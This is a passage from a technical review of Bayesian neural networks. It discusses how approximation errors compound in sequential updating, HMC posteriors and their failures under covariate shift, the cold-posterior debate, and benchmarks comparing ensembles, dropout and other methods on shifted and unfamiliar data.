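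### How small errors compound

An approximation error that is harmless once can become serious when each approximate posterior is the next prior. Suppose an agent estimates a fixed quantity from observations with noise variance 1, starting from a prior with variance 1. After each observation, its approximation gets the variance wrong by the same factor $c$. If $\lambda_t$ is the precision (one divided by the variance) after $t$ observations, then

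$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}+1}{c}.$$

With $c=1$ the agent updates exactly. The table gives its standard deviation when the variance at each step is right, 10% too small or 10% too large.

| Observations | Exact | 10% too small each time | 10% too large each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.32 |

If the agent had processed all 50 observations together and made the 10% error once, its standard deviation would have been 0.13 or 0.15 instead of 0.14. Repeating the error makes the standard deviation either about one sixth of the correct value or more than double it.

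The estimate also becomes less accurate. When the variance is too small, the agent soon stops learning, and the first of the 50 observations counts about 175 times as much as the last. When the variance is too large, the agent forgets earlier observations, so the last counts about 107 times as much as the first, and the belief never gets narrower than 0.32 however many observations follow. Real errors vary in size and direction and may partly cancel out, but an approximation with a consistent bias will repeat that bias at every update.

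### Static use, retraining and deliberate forgetting

Many applications don't require a network to update after training. A hospital might train an image classifier once, test it and then use it unchanged for a year. Pituk and colleagues accept that Bayesian neural networks can do well in such static tasks. These tasks need accurate, calibrated predictions, which a network can make even if it can't update correctly. But an agent does need to update correctly if it learns as it works or uses its uncertainty to decide what to learn next.

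An agent that stores all its data and retrains from scratch doesn't need to pass on a posterior. Its results agree with joint training, apart from the randomness of training itself, because each retraining is joint training. This requires more computation and storage. An agent that retrains after each of 1,000 equal batches processes 500,500 batches in all, compared with 1,000 if it could update in sequence. Retraining also does not ensure coherence. In the comparison above, the deep ensemble and the dropout network both kept their old data, yet dropout was still the most incoherent method.

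Keeping a small sample of old data is a less demanding compromise. In a harder version of the digit test, where the network has to choose among all ten digits, variational continual learning scored 33%. A classifier that classified only the last pair of digits correctly would score about 20%. With 200 stored examples per task, the average rose to 53%, though results varied greatly between runs. The stored examples supply some of the information about old data that the posterior is supposed to hold. To stay consistent with Bayes' rule, the program has to leave them out of the posterior it passes on, or it would count them twice.

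Some newer methods deliberately discount old data. *Bayesian online natural gradient* (2024) allows the weights to change over time, as in a Kalman filter, and updates an approximate belief about their current values at every step. Old observations count for less because the weights may have changed since. This is still Bayesian updating, applied to a different model, and it is right to the extent that the world changes as the model assumes. Each update is still approximate, but the uncertainty added between steps may keep the belief from becoming so narrow that learning stops.

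Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting*, use a remembering window to limit how far back data can influence the posterior. They report that this reduces both catastrophic forgetting and what they call catastrophic remembering, in which a network retains old tasks so firmly that it can't learn new ones. They also report that the method keeps its uncertainty estimates reliable and outperforms standard methods that protect old weights. This may well be the better choice for a network of limited size, but it replaces the posterior given all the data with one that largely reflects recent data. The two coincide only if the older data provide no further information about the present. If a rare type of failure last occurred before the window began, the agent will forget it even though the risk is unchanged.

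Kessler and colleagues propose replacing sequential inference over weights with a method called ProtoCL. An ordinary network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the program keeps explicit probabilities for how common each class is and what its average list is. Both sets of probabilities have exact update formulas. For class frequencies, the program adds up counts, as in the Beta example. ProtoCL scored 94% on the ten-digit test, slightly ahead of the best earlier Bayesian method they tried. On a set of small color photographs in ten classes, it scored 56% against 51%, and training took six minutes instead of twelve hours.

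The comparison with plain variational continual learning isn't quite fair, because ProtoCL also stores 200 examples per task. Bayes' rule governs its class beliefs for a given network, but gradient descent keeps changing the network that produces the lists of numbers, so a class average calculated with an earlier version may be wrong for the current one. ProtoCL needs the stored examples to keep its class beliefs usable after these changes.

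## Would exact inference make the uncertainty reliable on unfamiliar inputs?

The methods described so far all replace the true posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute, so their failures may come from the approximation. If so, a good enough sampler would fix them. Alternatively, the model or the prior may make even the true posterior unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. One group has tried to get as close to the true posterior as possible, regardless of how much computation it took.

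### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC, the reference sampler, on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Their main test used a 20-layer network and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each as warm-up and keeping the next 240. Each sample took about an hour and 70,248 gradient calculations, each over the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as over 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, about 120,000 times the 500 epochs used for an ordinary network. The researchers ran HMC to find out how the posterior behaves and do not recommend it for practical use.

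On familiar data from CIFAR-10, the similar but harder CIFAR-100 and film reviews, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) had the best accuracy and log-likelihood, ahead of ensembles of 50 networks. On CIFAR-10, however, HMC was somewhat underconfident, and deep ensembles and mean-field networks were better calibrated. HMC's averaged predictions were reasonable, but individual samples were often extremely overconfident. For some images, a chain moved between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and a probability near 0.

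The samples also made it possible to check how well methods that need less computation reproduce the posterior's predictions. In the table, agreement is the share of test images that a method and HMC assign to the same class. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test photographs with added noise, blur and other damage.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement with HMC, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
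|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

On clean images, the deep ensemble matched HMC as closely as SGLD did and more closely than mean-field inference. The probabilities differed more than the predicted classes did. On average, the ensemble assigned 11.5 percentage points of probability to different classes than HMC did, compared with 13.6 for mean-field inference and 7.4 between HMC's own chains. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout.

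### Had the sampler converged?

No test can prove that a finite run of HMC has converged. The standard check, $\hat{R}$, compares the variance of samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within each chain. The ratio is close to 1 if the chains explore the same region. Izmailov and colleagues calculated it for each predicted probability on the test examples, and 91% of the values on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews were below 1.1. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains had not mixed fully in weight space.

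Two chains can settle on different weights that represent the same functions, so disagreement in their predictions is more of a concern than disagreement in their weights. One chain and the other two predicted different classes for 6% of clean images and 14% of corrupted ones, which makes HMC a somewhat imprecise reference on unfamiliar inputs. Sommer and Rügamer note that the study could run only a few chains and that later work on the same kinds of models relies much more on running many in parallel.

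Still, incomplete convergence is unlikely to explain the poor accuracy on corrupted images. That accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between runs, but it was six points below the deep ensemble's. By a proof described below, the exact posterior should also fail in the same way.

### Detection and corrupted images

The study tested unfamiliar data in two ways, with contrasting results. In the detection test, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from those of another dataset. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialized detectors.

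| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly better than the ensemble on both datasets. On house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs, it ranked about 12% of pairs incorrectly, compared with 1% for the Mahalanobis method. Even with inference close to the best available, then, the network was only moderately good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

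HMC was the worst method tested on corrupted images. Its average accuracy was about the same as a single network's, and under heavy corruption the single network did better than HMC's average of 720 networks. With the strongest pixelation, HMC scored 44% and the single network 69%, although HMC was more than five points ahead on clean images. Plain SGLD was the most accurate method on corrupted images, while the variant that agreed with HMC more often was less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

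### Weights that the data never test

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found a cause. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. Their value is zero, so the weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero and cannot affect the fit. If $w_0$ stands for these weights and $w_1$ for all the others, and the prior treats the two groups as independent, then

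$$p(w_0, w_1 \mid D) \propto p(w_0)\,\big[p(w_1)\,p(D \mid w_1)\big].$$

The data do not enter the factor for $w_0$, so the posterior over these weights equals their prior. Each posterior sample therefore includes a random draw of these weights from the prior.

Suppose there are 100 such pixels, the prior variance is 1, and noise in a new image sets each pixel to 0.5. A hidden unit then receives random input with standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5$, which may well swamp the signal from the digit. Ordinary training with weight decay would have driven the same weights to zero, since they add to the penalty and do nothing for the fit. The ordinary network therefore ignores the noise in these pixels. (The paper's MNIST networks had a smaller prior variance of 0.01, but one of the tests added noise with a standard deviation of 3. A hundred such pixels would then contribute random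 input with a standard deviation of about 3.)

Averaging over the posterior cancels the disturbance in a linear model, but not in a ReLU network. In a linear model, the random contributions have mean zero, so the forecast stays the same and only its uncertainty grows, as a user would want. Now suppose a ReLU unit normally receives an input of 1 and so outputs 1. With the added random input, it outputs 0 in 42% of samples and often far more than 1 in the rest, which raises its average output to 2.5. Later layers then receive values unlike any in training.

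Black pixels are the simplest case of a general result. Whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear relation, one combination of first-layer weights has the same posterior as prior. For example, if two sensors always give the same reading, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution and affects predictions once one sensor drifts. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across an image, so the relevant relations are between pixels within a small patch. Noise breaks these relations, while shifting the whole image preserves them, which is consistent with noise hurting HMC much more than shifts and rotations did.

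The researchers tested the theory by adding noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images badly damaged the Bayesian average's predictions but not the ordinary network's. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

The theory also explains why cruder methods avoid this problem. A deep ensemble averages networks whose idle weights have all decayed towards zero. SWAG collects weights late in training, after the same decay, and Monte Carlo dropout deletes units from a network trained in the ordinary way. Mean-field inference cannot represent a distribution in which only a combination of weights is free, so it largely avoids the problem, except with pixels that are always zero. A Gaussian approximation with full correlations would have the same problem as HMC. On MNIST digits with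 Gaussian noise, accuracy was 70.6% with ordinary training, 62.5% with mean-field inference and 43.2% with HMC, compared with about 98% for all three on clean digits.

A small dataset has a similar effect because it leaves many directions untested. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53.4% and ordinary training 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits both scored about 90%. An exact posterior under this prior is therefore most harmful when an agent has little experience.

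### A prior that repairs the damage, and its price

None of this is an error in applying Bayes' rule. The standard prior treats a pixel that has never varied as likely to matter as much as any other, and the data cannot contradict it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore changed the prior. Their EmpCov prior for the first layer is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior is wide in directions in which the inputs vary and has variance $\epsilon$ where they do not. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the random input in the example above would fall from 5 to 0.05.

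EmpCov made HMC roughly as robust as a deep ensemble for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. EmpCov did little against fog and changes in brightness, which shift all the pixels in the same direction. A second prior, which keeps the weights in each filter summing to nearly zero, helped with both. Neither prior is a complete solution. EmpCov did not help when the training images contained a misleading cue that was absent from the test images, and ordinary training still did better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

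The repair also has a drawback, because a network with the EmpCov prior practically ignores inputs that never varied in training, so its uncertainty barely responds when they change. This is appropriate when a pixel that was always black picks up noise, but it would be wrong when a warning light that had always been off turns on. The two cases look the same in the training data, so whoever sets the prior has to use other knowledge to distinguish them.

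Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, keep a single value for each weight and multiply the hidden units by random variables, which has much the same effect as corrupting the inputs during training. Of two otherwise similar networks, the one that started with twice as much noise had the better log-likelihood on clean images and at every level of corruption. They therefore add a term to the objective to keep the noise high. This can make predictions more robust, but it also makes the distribution wider than the usual variational objective would, and the extra width comes from a design choice rather than from the data.

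### What the prior over functions decides

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Their thought experiment has only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once the data have settled which hypothesis is right, no uncertainty remains, even on unfamiliar inputs.

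The tool example shows the same thing. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities: that a tool is right on 90% of all queries, or on 40%. It tries 20 short queries and gets 18 right answers. If it considered the two possibilities equally likely at first, the odds in favor of 90% are now about 60,000 to 1, and the agent is just as sure about long queries, which it has never tried. Its updating was exact, but it would be uncertain about long queries only if its prior had allowed the tool to behave differently on them.

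For a neural network, the relevant prior is the one over functions, which the architecture and the prior over weights determine together. A Gaussian process with the kernel from the first section has the behavior people hope for. Its posterior variance has the form

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $\beta_i$ are coefficients that depend on $x$ and the data. The first term is the same everywhere, and the sum is large only near training inputs. The uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the data cover that area.

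The kernel of a very wide ReLU network has neither feature, because its prior variance changes with the input and its covariance doesn't simply fall with distance. An extreme case is a ReLU network with one input and no bias terms, which can only represent a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. If the prior variance of the slope is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, then after 1,000 observations at $x=1$ the standard deviation is 0.01 there and only 0.1 at $x=10$. The Gaussian process from the first section would still have a standard deviation of 1.00 at $x=10$. Both calculations are exact, but they differ because under the ReLU prior the function's value at 10 is always ten times its value at 1.

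D'Angelo and Henning found milder forms of this in less artificial networks. On a two-dimensional problem, the uncertainty of a wide ReLU network did not follow the data well, and HMC on networks of moderate width gave similar results to exact inference in the infinite-width limit. In another test, the same network fitted the data under two different priors over its weights, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them. With exact inference on handwritten digits, a picture of clothing could get lower uncertainty than a digit from the test set.

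They also describe a conflict between predicting well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the data came from a periodic function, a periodic kernel had half the test error of the standard one (0.014 against 0.029) and higher evidence, so Bayesian model selection would prefer it. But its uncertainty stayed low far beyond the data, which made it useless for detection.

This low uncertainty can be defended as correct, but not when the prior is an accident of architecture that nobody believes, which is usually the case. The defense is that if the function really is periodic, the agent does know the answer at distant inputs. A posterior over functions is designed only to express how unsure the agent is of the answer, which is different from detecting that an input is unusual. On this view, D'Angelo and Henning have found a limit on what the uncertainty can be used for rather than a defect in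 it.

Their experiments were also small, using regression in one or two dimensions and 1,000 images per digit task. They concede that the link between uncertainty and data density may not hold for high-dimensional inputs, so even the well-behaved kernel may not help with photographs. HMC's detection scores of 0.857 and 0.881 show that ordinary network priors do produce a useful signal, though hardly a better one than an ensemble's.

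Changing the shape of the prior over weights is probably not enough to make the uncertainty reliable on unfamiliar inputs. On film reviews, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues got accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9% with three different families of prior, and they argue that architecture matters more. Heavier-tailed priors also didn't fix the weakness on corrupted images. D'Angelo and Henning note that a designer can choose a prior that gives the functions particular properties, but current methods enforce those properties only on inputs specified in advance, and the designer doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

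Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new input. They create artificial shifts by drawing small samples from the training data, then train a network to produce a suitable posterior for each input. They report better accuracy and calibration under covariate shift than existing methods. They also point out that an input's distance from the training data can be a misleading guide to uncertainty. A classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes will do well on extreme inputs, whereas one trained only on extremes may fail near the boundary. Because the method gives the agent a different posterior over the weights for each input, it loses the single posterior that explicit updating maintains.

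Better samplers have produced some encouraging results. In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which makes the samples more diverse. They report greater robustness on unfamiliar images. Sommer and Rügamer cite a test in which researchers sampled 218 million of a language model's 8 billion weights. The detection score rose from 0.80 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.95, while the loss on English text rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.40. The comparison was with a single network, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble would have done as well.

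### The dispute over cold posteriors

A separate line of evidence suggests that something may be wrong with the standard posterior even on familiar data. Researchers can sharpen a posterior by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of $T = 1$. Lower temperatures give a "cold" posterior, in which each observation counts as if it had happened several times. In the tool example, cooling to $T = 0.1$ turns Beta(9,3), the belief after ten calls, into Beta(81,21), the belief that a hundred calls would have justified.

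Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that their Bayesian networks did worse than a single ordinary network at $T=1$, and that cooling improved them considerably. If correct Bayesian updating gives worse predictions than exaggerating the evidence, then the likelihood, the prior or the inference must be wrong.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. When they reran the 2020 code on CIFAR-10, cooling to $T = 0.1$ raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. With their own HMC sampler on film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried.

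*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes from earlier work that the cold posterior effect has several causes, which all seem to involve either underfitting or assuming more noise in the labels than there is. It describes how data augmentation could be one cause. The usual implementation undercounts the training data, which weakens the likelihood and leaves the posterior too wide. Label noise can be overestimated because carefully curated image datasets have few wrong labels, and a standard classifier's likelihood does not take this into account. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, and that a wrong model is not a sufficient explanation because it can also cause overfitting.

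Augmentation doesn't fully explain why cooling helps, however. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built models with a proper likelihood for augmented data, and cooling still helped. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, used no augmentation. They tested seven approximate inference methods with four families of prior on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The family of prior made little difference, but the inference method mattered a lot. Cooling clearly helped mean-field methods, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation and mattered less for ensembles whose members are trained to repel one another. Cheng and colleagues kept the priors' settings fixed and tuned for accuracy, so better-tuned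 priors might matter more.

Mean-field methods have a specific explanation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods can overestimate the uncertainty of predictions even though they underestimate the uncertainty of weights. In the earlier example of two positively correlated weights, mean-field inference gave their sum a standard deviation of 0.62, which was too small. If the correlation is instead −0.9, as can happen when the data mainly determine the sum, mean-field inference still gives 0.62, but the correct value is 0.45. Cooling to about $T = 0.53$ would correct this prediction.

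These results are fairly consistent. Networks show little sign of needing cooling under HMC without augmentation, so the effect is weak evidence against Bayesian inference itself. Cooling often does help with approximations that are practical to compute, and Cheng and colleagues sensibly advise choosing the temperature on validation data. But validation data usually resemble the training data, so the chosen temperature may not suit unfamiliar inputs.

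Cooling can partly offset the problem of untested weights. At $T = 0.01$, the weights on the 100 black pixels have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the random input to a hidden unit falls from 5 to 0.5. On noisy MNIST digits, HMC at a very low temperature was about as robust as ordinary training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that cooling also helped with some other kinds of noise, but it made results worse on MNIST images with changed brightness or added stripes and brought no significant improvement on average. Cooling also narrows the belief about weights that the data did inform, unlike the EmpCov prior, which narrows it only where the inputs never varied. This makes the agent more certain than its evidence warrants.

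## How do the practical methods score on shifted and unfamiliar data?

Hardly anyone can run HMC on 512 chips, so most users need to know how methods that use less compute perform when the inputs change. Benchmarks often merge calibration on drifting inputs with detection, which means giving unfamiliar inputs higher uncertainty than familiar ones.

### How to score detection

Suppose a program flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged, for every possible threshold. The usual detection score is the area under this curve, or AUROC. If $u(x)$ is the uncertainty at input $x$, the area equals

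$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(u(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > u(x_{\text{familiar}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(u(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) = u(x_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

for one random input of each kind. The detection scores for HMC in the previous section were AUROCs. If four familiar inputs have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5.

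Only the order of the uncertainties matters, so AUROC contains no information about calibration. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, shows this well. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

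The user chooses $T$ on validation data. Unlike the posterior temperature in the previous section, $T$ acts on a trained network's outputs. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, confidence is 98% at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=2$. Raising $T$ lowers confidence on every input but, with two classes, never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so calibration may improve greatly while the AUROC stays the same. The agent that always states 82% for its search tool is calibrated on its usual questions, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

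A detector with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. One of the detectors described below had an average AUROC of 0.94, and it flagged 20% of familiar inputs at the threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar ones. If 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 inputs will produce 95 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones.

### Corrupted images and the 2019 benchmark

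Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the comparison that later studies build on. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, then tested the classifiers on copies damaged in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Each ensemble had ten networks, while dropout and variational inference averaged 128 predictions per image. The table gives the expected calibration error over the 80 damaged test sets. A quarter of these sets had an error above the upper quartile.

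| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

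Every method got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling did well on mild damage but much less well on severe damage, because it uses a single number, fitted to clean images, however damaged a new image is. Dropout matched the ensemble at the median on CIFAR-10 but did worse than it on the harder datasets. Applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer hardly helped on CIFAR-10.

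Dropout was well calibrated on ImageNet, but its Brier score was slightly worse than a single network's. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better, and it reflects how informative the forecasts are as well as how well calibrated they are. Dropout's median was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for a single network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

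To test whether ensembles perform better just because they contain more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single and dropout networks. This brought no improvement on data with medium or heavy damage. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

The ranking changed on other kinds of data. Mean-field inference was the best method on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but it performed so badly on a dataset of 37 million advertisements that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. They simulated drift in the advertisement data by replacing categories with random ones. A single network then had a median calibration error of 0.097, which temperature scaling raised to 0.113. The ensemble did no better than the single network, at 0.100, and dropout did best, at 0.085.

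Ovadia and colleagues compared distributions of uncertainty, rather than AUROCs, on wholly unfamiliar data. Most networks trained on digits were highly confident about pictures of letters. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest uncertainty of all the methods, although ensembles were better calibrated on heavily corrupted images.

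A more realistic test used DNA sequences from bacteria. The networks learned ten classes, and the test mixed these with 60 new ones. Any prediction for a sequence from a new class was wrong. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Dropout's effect on calibration also depended on the network. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, tested three architectures on familiar CIFAR-10 images. Dropout reduced the calibration error of one from 0.068 to 0.042 but slightly increased it for the other two.

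### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy?

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested a larger set of methods, including SWAG, IVON and the last-layer Laplace approximation. They also reported a signed calibration error, which is accuracy minus average confidence, without the absolute value. The table shows how far confidence, calculated from this error, fell when accuracy did between clean CIFAR-10 images and the most heavily corrupted ones.

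| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Confidence, clean | Confidence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 68.9% | 97.0% | 90.6% |
| Mean-field inference | 89.8% | 58.4% | 94.4% | 85.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 62.9% | 92.0% | 77.0% |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 69.6% | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | 94.1% | 80.8% |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 94.0% | 72.8% | 84.1% | 64.6% |
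| HMC | 90.3% | 59.2% | 83.5% | 64.6% |

The single network's accuracy fell by 24 points, but its confidence fell by only 6. With dropout, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by 15. SWAG appears almost perfectly calibrated on corrupted images, partly because it was underconfident on clean ones, so its accuracy could drop some way before it was lower than its confidence.

The confidence of the ensemble of SWAG networks followed the decline in accuracy most closely. It was about 10 points too low on clean images and 8 points too low on corrupted ones. This gives the ensemble a high expected calibration error, but a roughly constant gap may be better for an agent than one that grows under shift, because clean validation data are enough to measure and correct a constant gap. The correction would still need testing on other shifts.

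### Cameras, satellites and online comments

Seligmann and colleagues also used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications rather than artificial corruption. In almost all of these tests, they fine-tuned a network already trained on other data.

In one task, the network identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the test images come from new locations. The calibration error was 0.140 for a single network, 0.138 with dropout, 0.117 with SWAG and 0.019 with a deep ensemble. Dropout made almost no difference here, although it had looked good on mildly corrupted images.

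Another task is to classify land use in satellite images from years that were not in the training data. In the region with the lowest accuracy, the ensemble was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 61%. A single network was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 84%. The ensemble clearly helped, but an agent that trusted either set of probabilities would make serious mistakes.

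The advantage of ensembles disappeared on text. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognize toxic comments, and measured calibration on the demographic group for which accuracy was lowest:

| Method | Accuracy, worst group | Calibration error, worst group | Calibration error, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | 0.353 | 0.012 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 0.349 | 0.010 |
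| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | 0.417 | 0.007 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | 0.197 | 0.152 |
| Mean-field, last layer only | 53.7% | 0.362 | 0.056 |

The single network was off by about 1 percentage point over all comments but by 35 points for one group. An overall calibration score can therefore be excellent while the probabilities are badly wrong for some of the people an agent deals with. SWAG nearly halved the error for the worst group, but it was underconfident by 15 points overall. It seems to have lowered confidence everywhere rather than identified the comments the model was likely to get wrong.

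Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble failed because all its members started from the same pretrained weights and ended at the same peak of the posterior. This can't be the full explanation, because their image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights and still gained a lot. The researchers note that both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

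Calibration error alone can be misleading. In an image task with 1,139 genetic treatments, IVON applied to the last layer had a calibration error of 0.009, lower than the deep ensemble's 0.071. But it classified only 0.3% of images correctly, compared with the ensemble's 12.2%. Its calibration error was low because its confidence was about as low as its accuracy.

The other result comes from a small dataset on the energy use of buildings. On an ordinary split into training and test data, mean-field inference had a better test log-likelihood (−0.98) than a single network (−1.70) or an ensemble (−1.24). When the test data came from a gap in the training inputs, mean-field inference fell to −64.3, compared with −7.7 for the single network and −4.4 for the ensemble. The mean-field figure varied enormously between gaps, but one would expect a worse score from a method that tends to be overconfident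 between groups of data.

Many of the 2019 findings still hold. Accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict calibration under shift, and ensembles remain the safest choice for image classifiers. Fine-tuned language models are the main exception to the case for ensembles.

### Combining ensembles with Bayesian networks

An ensemble covers several peaks of the posterior, and methods such as SWAG describe the area around one peak, so combining them should work better than either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture, added SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation to each network, and then formed ensembles of 2 to 20 networks.

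The Bayesian versions clearly did better with a single network, but lost that advantage as the ensembles grew. On CIFAR-100, the average log-likelihood on familiar images was −1.022 for a single ordinary network and −0.960 with SWAG. With 20 networks, it was −0.755 for the plain ensemble and −0.772 for the SWAG ensemble. The plain ensemble also had a lower calibration error, 0.049 against 0.079.

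Averaging well-calibrated classifiers can produce a poorly calibrated ensemble. Suppose three classifiers make independent errors, and each chooses between two classes with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated. All three agree in 52% of cases, with an average confidence of 80%. In the other 48%, one disagrees, and the average confidence in the majority's answer is (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60%. Overall, the ensemble's confidence averages about 70%, but its answer is right about 90% of the time. Averaging can correct overconfidence in the members, but it produces an underconfident ensemble when they are already calibrated. Jordahn and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for their results, since they had tuned each Bayesian network individually.

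They also multiplied the width of each member's Gaussian by a factor below one, which improved the log-likelihood on familiar images in almost every case. At a width of zero, each member has only one weight setting, as in an ordinary ensemble.

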